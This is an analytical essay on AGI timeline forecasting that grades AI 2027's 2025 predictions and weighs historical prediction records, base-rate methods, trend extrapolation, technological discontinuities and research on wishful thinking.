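The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to check than most forecasts because it contains many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives an overall pace of about 65% for the measurable predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July as more data arrived.

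| Measure | *AI 2027*'s prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, from 72% at the start | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

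The first three rows come from the *AI 2027* team and the last from Todd. *AI 2027* projected a 13-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, but models gained 2.5. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on the benchmark. They predicted a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. Revenue again exceeded the forecasts.

The score for the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. The originally published graph contained an error, and METR's 80% horizon has grown at only 66% of the pace it showed. Measured against a typical run of the model the graph was supposed to be based on, the pace is 104%. The 66% figure is the fairer score for what readers saw in 2025, but the 104% figure is more useful for judging the model.

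The result also depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging within categories first puts progress at 58% to 66% of the forecast pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the forecasters trust that method less. Their measure of how much AI speeds up research fell behind schedule mainly because they lowered their estimate for early 2025, not because anyone had measured slow growth. Todd's figure of 70–90% therefore seems slightly generous, though he is right that few other detailed forecasts have come as close.

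In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, everything after April 2025 would take a third longer, and that period would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The forecasters made the same calculation at 65% and got late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

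A single pace of progress is weak support for those dates. The predictions for 2025 concerned unreliable agents, benchmark scores and company finances, while the events of 2027 depend on AI taking over AI research, a process that had barely begun in the scenario's first year. A good score on the 2025 predictions is evidence that the forecasters understand ordinary progress in AI, but predicting the later events requires much more than that.

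### Company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders have made some of the boldest forecasts. Todd judges that they were only a little too optimistic, and that events they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is a rule of thumb rather than a score, and taking up to three times as long as promised is a small error only when the promised wait is short. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", according to Sarma and colleagues. If that wait also turned out to be one to three times as long as predicted, the systems could arrive any time between now and early 2031.

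Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. That forecast is hard to prove wrong, because "could" allows for any later date. In January 2026 he predicted more specifically that models would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. That prediction can't be marked wrong until January 2028. Anthropic's own forecast period ends in a few months, and success by then looks unlikely because METR's staff graded the research designs as only "borderline" in November.

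Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made a forecast with a clearer deadline, and it was wrong. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of 2025, the best model on METR's chart, Claude Opus 4.5, failed about half the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours.

Sceptics have also made failed predictions. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems. Even if some of the proofs turn out to be faulty, Marcus's description now looks wrong. ARC Prize's prediction about its newest games also failed.

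Musk was wrong about something close to AGI, while the sceptics were wrong about particular abilities, which AI gained sooner than they expected. Marcus's forecast that AGI has almost no chance of arriving before about March 2028 is still open. So far, the optimists have done better on tasks with checkable answers, and the sceptics have done better on claims of general, human-level ability.

### Why these scores don't validate a date for AGI

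Sarma and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about trusting whoever has forecast best since 2025. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a scored forecast of it. A person can also be well calibrated on precise questions about next year, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but badly calibrated on vague questions about the next few decades. Metaculus has a good record on precise, short-term questions, but that doesn't show that its 2033 date for AGI is reliable.

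AI researchers know the technology but mostly lack a forecasting record, while superforecasters have the record but know less about AI. Sarma and colleagues find no evidence on how to weight the two groups. Discussion may not help much, since superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed sharply about the risks of AI after months of debate. Experts also disagree among themselves. In a 2025 survey of the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

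The panel's answers show why a correct short-range forecast is a weak test of a long-range one. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028 and expects AGI in 2047. Even if the first date is exactly right, the forecast for the next 19 years remains untested. The experts' dates are 2030 and 2050, which leaves a gap of 20 years. Nearly everything the two sides dispute concerns what happens in that gap, including whether AI will also succeed at work that software can't check and whether current methods will need a new idea.

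If the first milestone arrives two years early, the forecaster must decide how far to move the second. Someone who thinks the remaining work will go faster for the same reasons might shorten the whole 19 years. Someone who thinks software is a special case might move AGI by two years or not at all. Both responses are consistent with the evidence, and the benchmark scores alone can't show which is correct.

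Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. The distinction is sensible, but "robust" here means that different methods agree, not that they have proved accurate. Forecasters read the same charts and one another's work, so surveys, websites and models can move together and all be wrong. Still, the repeated underestimates are a good reason to expect faster progress on the next similar tests than the typical panelist does.

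Forecasts of milestones closer to AGI would be more informative. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes weeks-long software projects on its own, or that automates more than half of AI research. People who expect AGI to be far off would have to reconsider their assumptions if either happened, as would people who expect it soon if benchmark scores kept rising without these milestones being reached.

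## Base rates from earlier predicted breakthroughs

AI researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Their record gives a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Forecasts of other technologies give several others, and the rates vary widely.

### Dated predictions about AI

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, expected ten researchers to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, include the workshop among their five case studies. Two of the people who attended, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, later made the best-known failed predictions in AI:

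| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, with Allen Newell (1957): a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon, with Newell (1957): a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had proposed, in 1996 |
| Simon (1965): machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1985 | Has not happened |
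| Minsky (1967): researchers will largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation | 1990s | Did not happen |
| Minsky, as quoted in Life magazine (1970): a machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Did not happen |

Minsky reportedly said later that Life had misquoted him. Even without that entry, the narrow achievements took about four times as long as predicted, and none of the general ones arrived by their predicted dates. At the same ratio, an achievement forecast to take two years would take eight.

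More recent predictions failed in a different way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The Mayo Clinic has since expanded its radiology staff by more than half. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and perform procedures, so even a correct forecast about reading images would have been a poor guide to the future of the profession.

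Also in 2016, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. A prediction of driverless taxis somewhere by 2021 would therefore have been right, while the forecasts that failed were that cars would drive themselves almost everywhere or replace most drivers.

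The early researchers overestimated what machines could do. The forecasts of 2016 were more accurate about the technology, but were mostly wrong about how much of a job it would cover and how quickly it would spread. Those later errors are weaker evidence against forecasts like the AI Futures Project's, which concern only whether a capability exists inside an AI company.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of AI dates

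A list of famous failures may leave out less memorable forecasts that did better. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a more systematic collection, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

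The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important but far enough off that nobody will check the prediction during their careers.

The data give almost no support to a second theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 60 years around that date, about 17% would have fallen within those five years anyway.

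The paper's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers. It compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 others and found 34% and 39% of them in the 16-to-25-year range. This finding was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data contain no column for expertise. The column behind the comparison apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted an edited version of the data by profession:

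| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who chose to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it within 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Each group was also small.

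The clustering remains after the correction, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 3.4%. The median wait is then 20 years, however many years have already passed without success, so a forecaster could consistently say "20 years" every time. But the length of the wait should change such a forecaster's mind, because if the chance had been 3.4% a year since 1956, the probability of 70 years without AGI would be only about 9%.

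Armstrong and Sotala also found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and all had failed. As long as AGI doesn't exist, every expired prediction of it must be wrong, just as every expired prediction of powered flight was wrong before December 1903. The 15 failures are therefore less informative than 15 independent mistakes would be.

Their more useful suggestion is to ask what kind of work remains. They call sustained effort with known methods "grind" and unexpected new ideas "insight". People can often estimate how long grind will take, since they have done similar work before and learned from the results. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because they can't tell how many ideas are missing. A trend forecast of AGI treats the remaining work as grind. If Metz is right that AGI needs at least one new idea, these forecasters have misclassified the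 problem.

### Fusion, flight and nuclear energy

Fusion power is the standard example of a technology that is always predicted to be decades away. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that scientists would control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion power plant exists today.

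Fusion research shows that a curve can track progress well without predicting when a technology will be ready. The usual measure of progress is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long its energy stays confined in the reactor. This product rose about 10,000-fold from the late 1960s to the late 1990s, to within roughly a factor of ten of what a power plant needs. It then hardly changed for two decades because the next step required a much larger machine, which is still unfinished.

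Low funding also contributed to fusion's missed dates. A 1976 US government plan gave several dates for a demonstration reactor, each tied to a budget, with no reactor at all under the smallest budget. Actual spending later fell below even that level, so the missed dates cannot all be counted as errors about physics. Spending by AI companies, by contrast, has grown faster than most people expected.

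Flight and nuclear energy arrived soon after experts had doubted them. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Almost ten weeks before that flight, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called getting power from atoms "moonshine". Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and he achieved one in December 1942.

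Even people as well informed as Wright and Fermi can fail to see a nearby breakthrough coming. But their stories don't show that today's sceptics are wrong, because people retell them for the doubters' mistakes and rarely mention the many times experts doubted something that never arrived.

### Hit rates in systematic reviews

Systematic reviews try to avoid this selection by scoring every forecast in a defined set. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, did this for predictions made in the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a war novel, and asked ten senior army scientists to score each one from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if some country had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use. The average score was 0.76.

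Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of technology. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Kott and Perconti compare this with a 2002 paper by Richard Albright on forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that falling costs and rising capabilities in computing were already visible in 1967.

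Other reviews that Kott and Perconti summarise used different tests. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 scenarios for mental health care 30 years after a 1981 study had predicted which would happen. Fye and colleagues examined forecasts that gave a year for a technological event, and counted a forecast as correct if it was early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait.

| Review | Time ahead | Result |
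|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | About 80% right in computing and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | 72% right |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | Average score of 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | 38–39% right |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% right |

Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from differences in scoring. Suppose someone predicts that a technology will arrive in 20 years and it arrives in 10. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the technology exists by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they allow an error of only six years. For a two-year forecast of AGI, Fye and colleagues' rule would allow an error of about seven months either way.

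Easy predictions also raise the score. One of the 81 military statements is that a cruise missile will be stealthy, and the US Air Force already had such a missile when the forecaster wrote. Kott and Perconti turned statements that something was possible into statements that it would happen, which may have lowered the score. Most importantly, they didn't count the technologies that forecasters had failed to predict, so a list of 81 mostly correct forecasts could still have missed whatever changed warfare most.

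How accurate past predictions appear depends heavily on who grades them, as a disagreement from 2022 shows. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a scoring of old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that the record of futurists seemed "fine". The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists, found that most of them were rarely right, and argued that Karnofsky's graders had given credit for vague or easy predictions. Both could be right about their own samples, but their results can't be combined into one hit rate for futurists, let alone applied to AGI.

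The reviews support expecting more accurate forecasts in computing than in other fields. But most of the successful forecasts concerned particular devices and functions. AGI is a much broader goal, and the evidence from the 1950s and 1960s suggests that people are worse at predicting when it will arrive than when its parts will.

### Forecast errors when people extend a trend

Simon and Minsky didn't extrapolate from a measured trend, so their failures are weak evidence about how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For every possible starting year, they used only the data available by then to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to check.

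Their model is a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost depends on the last one:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

A bad year permanently shifts the path, because the next year starts from the new level. This differs from fitting a straight line and assuming that costs will return to it. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is:

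K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that add up over time. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend's slope slightly wrongly, which matters more and more as the forecast gets longer. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 K | 1.1 K |
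| 5 | 4.5 K | 2.8 K |
| 10 | 7.7 K | 4.3 K |
| 20 | 14.1 K | 7.2 K |

The formula predicted well how errors grow with time, but actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. After Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model for this, it also described how often large errors occurred. This is evidence for trend extrapolation, since the same simple method worked across very different industries without any knowledge of how they operate.

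However, faster progress was also less certain. The logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24. For DNA sequencing, the figures were 0.84 and 0.83. The ratio of shocks to trend in these two cases can be used to estimate roughly how far off an AI forecast might be. METR's time-horizon series covers about seven yearly changes, from 2019 to 2026, so a forecast two years ahead would have a typical error of about 1.96 times the typical yearly shock. If shocks to time horizons are as large relative to the trend as they were for transistors, that error equals about 11 months of progress. With the ratio for DNA sequencing, it is almost two years. Allowing for shocks that carry over from one year to the next adds about 40% to either figure.

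The estimate of one to two years gives only a sense of scale, because time horizons are not costs and AI progress could be steadier or more erratic than either example. It is about the same as the difference between the dates that METR's fastest and slowest growth rates imply for a working-year horizon. The estimate applies in both directions, so a sceptic can't use it to argue only for later dates.

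The test somewhat favored extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells appeared within two years of each other in the 1950s, and forecasters then had no cost trend to show which would get cheaper. AI is already past that stage, since its measured abilities have been rising for years. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also seemed slightly too optimistic, though few technologies had enough data to test this.

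Expert judgement sometimes did much worse. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. By contrast, the cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year from 1980. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, and prices have since fallen faster than the trend.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Wright's law, which ties cost to the total amount an industry has produced. Although Wright's law proposes a cause for progress, it forecast only slightly better than a simple time trend, and when one method was far off, the other was usually wrong in the same direction. The AI Futures Model, which ties time horizons to effective compute, may have the same weakness. If so, its agreement with a plain extrapolation would add little confidence.

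None of these tests involved a threshold like AGI. They show that forecasters can often predict roughly what a solar panel will cost in ten years, but not that anyone can predict which price will make a country close its coal plants.

### How often trends jump

A new idea could also make a trend leap ahead, as Metz allows when he says the missing idea could come tomorrow. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search for such leaps in 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The team found ten events that each added more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The clearest is probably the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

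Large jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade. The rate is probably lower for ordinary trends, since the team chose many of its cases because someone had suggested they contained a jump. But the large jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump.

Some jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster year after year, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped. AI could take over a job in the same way. If the job needs five abilities and AI has mastered four, AI may be of limited use, and a modest improvement in the fifth could have a sudden effect. Anyone tracking each ability separately could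 have some warning.

Whether an event looks like a jump depends on what people measure. Grace found that nuclear weapons brought no clear leap in explosive power per dollar. Commenters on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* also disagreed about how sudden the bomb was. One argued that much of the work was scaling up uranium and plutonium production. Another objected to choosing the measure and the period to fit a story.

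The history of ship sizes is a warning about superexponential growth, which some AI forecasts assume. British warships grew along a curve that seemed to approach infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an ordinary trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve. It lost money for years, and shipbuilders took about four decades to build a larger ship. The accelerating curve fitted the earlier data better than an exponential did, but it failed just before the date at which it would have reached infinity.

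### A base rate after 70 years without AGI

Someone who knew nothing about AI except that people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 could still estimate its chances. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n trials with no success, the chance of success on the next one is:

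1 / (n + 2)

With 70 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. To find the chance for ten years, multiply the yearly chances of failure, which rise slightly each time:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Almost all the terms cancel, and the chance of success is 1 − 71/81 = 10/81, or about 12%. The chance of success in the next two years is 2/73, or 2.7%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, begins with the same rule. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and calculates a 20% chance that it arrives between 2020 and 2036. He then shows that the rule is badly flawed for this purpose. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should be that confident about an ambitious project with no results. The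 answer also depends on the length of a trial. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

His solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then under his preferred settings the chance after n years of failure is 1/(N + n), and over the next k years it is k/(N + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2. Davidson favoured values of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle. Applied after 70 years of failure, his formula gives:

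| Chance in the first year, 1956 | Chance in the next two years | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.7% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The 70 years of failure affect this estimate less than critics of AGI forecasts might expect. If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, they lower it only to 1/370. The estimate is low mostly because it assumes from the start that AGI is hard, which the failures didn't establish.

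The start date matters too. Davidson tested its effect with Laplace's rule, which exaggerates it. Counting from 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was under way, gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000, by when he thinks researchers could afford about as much computing power as a brain uses, gives 43%. The argument for a late start is that failures on machines that were far too weak are poor evidence of what powerful ones can do.

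Davidson also varied what counts as a trial. Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did. He also tried counting a trial each time the total work by researchers, or the computing power used for the largest systems, grows by a fixed percentage. When either grows quickly, one decade can contain as many trials as several earlier ones. Under his central assumptions about difficulty, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research work and 15% with computing power. With a high chance of success on the first trial and a start in 2000, the figures are 12%, 25% and 28%.

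Davidson combined these versions, including a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. His weights come from intuition, as he acknowledges. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argued that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning and that the method is therefore useless. Davidson answers a similar objection by noting that the method doesn't need literal trials. The formula represents a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take, with a long tail for the possibility that it takes centuries. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the choice of N is still just as subjective.

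### Choosing the reference class

To choose N, Davidson looked at reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might resemble AGI. One contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. If half of all such projects succeed within 75 years, N is 76, and after 70 years of failure the formula gives a 6.5% chance for the next ten years. But his list includes only technologies that people eventually built. Adding fusion and other unfinished projects would lengthen the median and lower the chance.

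Another reference class contains technologies that transform work and society. Davidson illustrates its use with made-up numbers. If developments that affect automation as much as AGI would came less than once a century, the chance in any year would be below 1%. Someone who expects AGI to resemble a more ordinary product, such as a better search engine, would reject this class and choose a much higher figure. Davidson considers all his reference-class arguments fairly weak and thinks people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

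One way to test a base rate is to apply it to other members of the class. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that extend life faster than people age. Someone who gives AGI a probability of 8% because it is an ambitious technological goal should give these goals a similar probability or explain what makes AGI different. The obvious explanation is that AI has much more funding and measurable progress, but this relies on evidence the base rate was supposed to exclude.

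Memory also distorts the choice. Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous because they failed so badly. Far fewer people remember the computer scientist Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 British and American researchers, nearly all of whom expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala's database counts the survey as one prediction, so a few optimists outweigh dozens of more cautious researchers. Critics who describe the field as uniformly overconfident are relying on a selective record.

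Some past forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year, a pace at which they would beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a machine could pass for human with 30% of questioners after five minutes. His date was too early, but far closer than Simon's. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

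The right reference class therefore depends on the claim. For a forecast that time horizons will keep doubling for another year, the best comparison is Farmer and Lafond's trends, which were fairly predictable. For a forecast that AGI will exist in 2027, the history of dated AGI predictions and Davidson's slower technological projects are more relevant, even if the forecaster reached that date by extrapolating the time-horizon trend.

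### How far current evidence should move the estimate

A base rate is only a starting point, and Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Today's systems write software, pass most exams and help with AI research, so the omission now probably makes his figures too low.

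The size of the correction depends on a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the present evidence is if AGI is coming soon than if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. To reach an even chance of AGI within ten years, a forecaster who starts from Laplace's rule needs a ratio of about 7, and one who starts with N at 300 needs about 37. For an even chance within two years, the ratios are about 36 and 185.

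If AGI were going to arrive within two years, people would almost certainly see systems at least as capable as today's. A likelihood ratio of 185 therefore requires that such systems would appear in only about one in 185 of the cases where AGI was further away. The history of computer chess is a reason for caution, because a sign that had looked almost conclusive appeared decades before AGI. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later, but it could only play chess.

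Present systems are much stronger evidence than Deep Blue was, because one model can do thousands of different tasks. Suppose the ratio is 20, for both periods:

| Starting point | AGI within two years | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 36% | 74% |
| First-year chance of 1/300 | 10% | 35% |

The ratio of 20 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the true ratio, since that would require many past cases of systems like today's and a record of what followed. But the table shows how strong the evidence must be to support a confident two-year forecast. A low base rate also doesn't justify ignoring the next decade, because even a ratio of 5 raises a starting probability of 2.6% to a 12% chance of AGI within ten years.

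Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A forecaster who measures effort in computing power has already raised the estimate because AI companies are building larger systems. Those systems' high benchmark scores result partly from the same growth, so raising the estimate by another large amount because of the scores would overstate the evidence.

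## Whether wishful thinking explains the forecasts

Nobody can measure how strongly today's AI systems point to AGI, so forecasters have to judge it, and their hopes could affect the judgement. Wishful thinking, which psychologists also call desirability bias, means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, stress that the wish must cause the expectation. People can want something, expect it and be wrong even if their hopes didn't influence what they expected.

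Metz's charge of wishful thinking holds for a forecaster only if, with the same evidence, they would have given a later date had AGI seemed less appealing. It is easy to confuse with other complaints. A chief executive who privately expects AGI in 2040 but tells investors 2028 is making a sales pitch. A forecaster who picks 2028 because respected friends did is following the herd, and one whose date comes from a bug in a program has simply made a mistake.

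### What experiments show

People often expect what they hope for. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. The study *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* found a correlation of 0.43 between how desirable experts considered a scenario and how probable they thought it was. But expectations may also shape wishes, since voters may warm to a likely winner and experts may come to like what they expect. To show that wishes affect expectations, researchers have to change what people want and see whether their expectations change too.

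In 1951 the psychologist Marks tested children for wishful thinking using packs of cards. In some packs, drawing a picture card won a point, and in others it lost one. When only a tenth of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, but none did if it would lose one. The effect was much smaller in later versions with adults.

Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of experiments like this one, leaving out Marks's own because its effect was so extreme:

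| What people gave | Event | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A definite prediction | Games of chance | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or confidence rating | Games of chance | None (0.01 standard deviations) |
| A probability | Contests and other realistic events | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

The first row means that someone who predicts an unwanted card half the time would predict a wanted one 69% of the time. People asked for a probability can work it out from the pack, but people asked for a prediction have to choose an outcome. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reported five further experiments supporting the explanation that people's guesses lean towards what they want.

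The realistic events in the third row included a darts contest between two arbitrary teams. People rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In another experiment, people could win $15 if a particular contestant won. The prize made them more optimistic only after they learned the result of the first round, which suggests that hopes affect how people interpret evidence.

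Those prizes were small, and stronger wishes might have larger effects. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) followed 386 American football fans through a 17-week season. The fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, although those teams won only half their games. Neither payments for accuracy nor seeing each week's results removed the bias. The fans did get better at telling which games their team would win, so a forecaster can learn from experience and still be too optimistic overall. The study measured the fans' preferences instead of changing them, so it can't completely rule out other causes.

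People can also give more weight to evidence about the future when it favours the outcome they want. During the 2016 US election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, showed 900 people evidence about who would win. People changed their minds more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they already expected. In another experiment, reported in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, people stopped gathering evidence sooner when it pointed to the conclusion they wanted. However, *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports finding no bias caused by motivation, including in a test that gave people all the information they needed.

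Fear may bias people's judgment more than hope does. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked people to identify patterns on a screen, some of which carried a one-in-three risk of an electric shock or a loss of money. Across four experiments with 1,114 people, participants correctly identified 78% of safe patterns and 70% of threatening ones. They tended not to see the patterns they dreaded, especially ambiguous ones. In a fifth experiment, the same bias appeared when people could lose money but not when they could gain it. Much larger bonuses for accuracy reduced the bias only in a task where extra effort helped people get the right answer.

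AGI forecasts involve ambiguous evidence and many guesses, so these experiments make some bias plausible, but they don't make it likely that bias explains most of the disagreement. A shift of 3 to 10 points, as in the darts contest, would not turn a 5% chance of AGI by 2028 into a 50% chance. Forecasters may care far more about AGI than volunteers care about darts, so their bias could be larger, but nobody has measured how much their hopes affect their forecasts.

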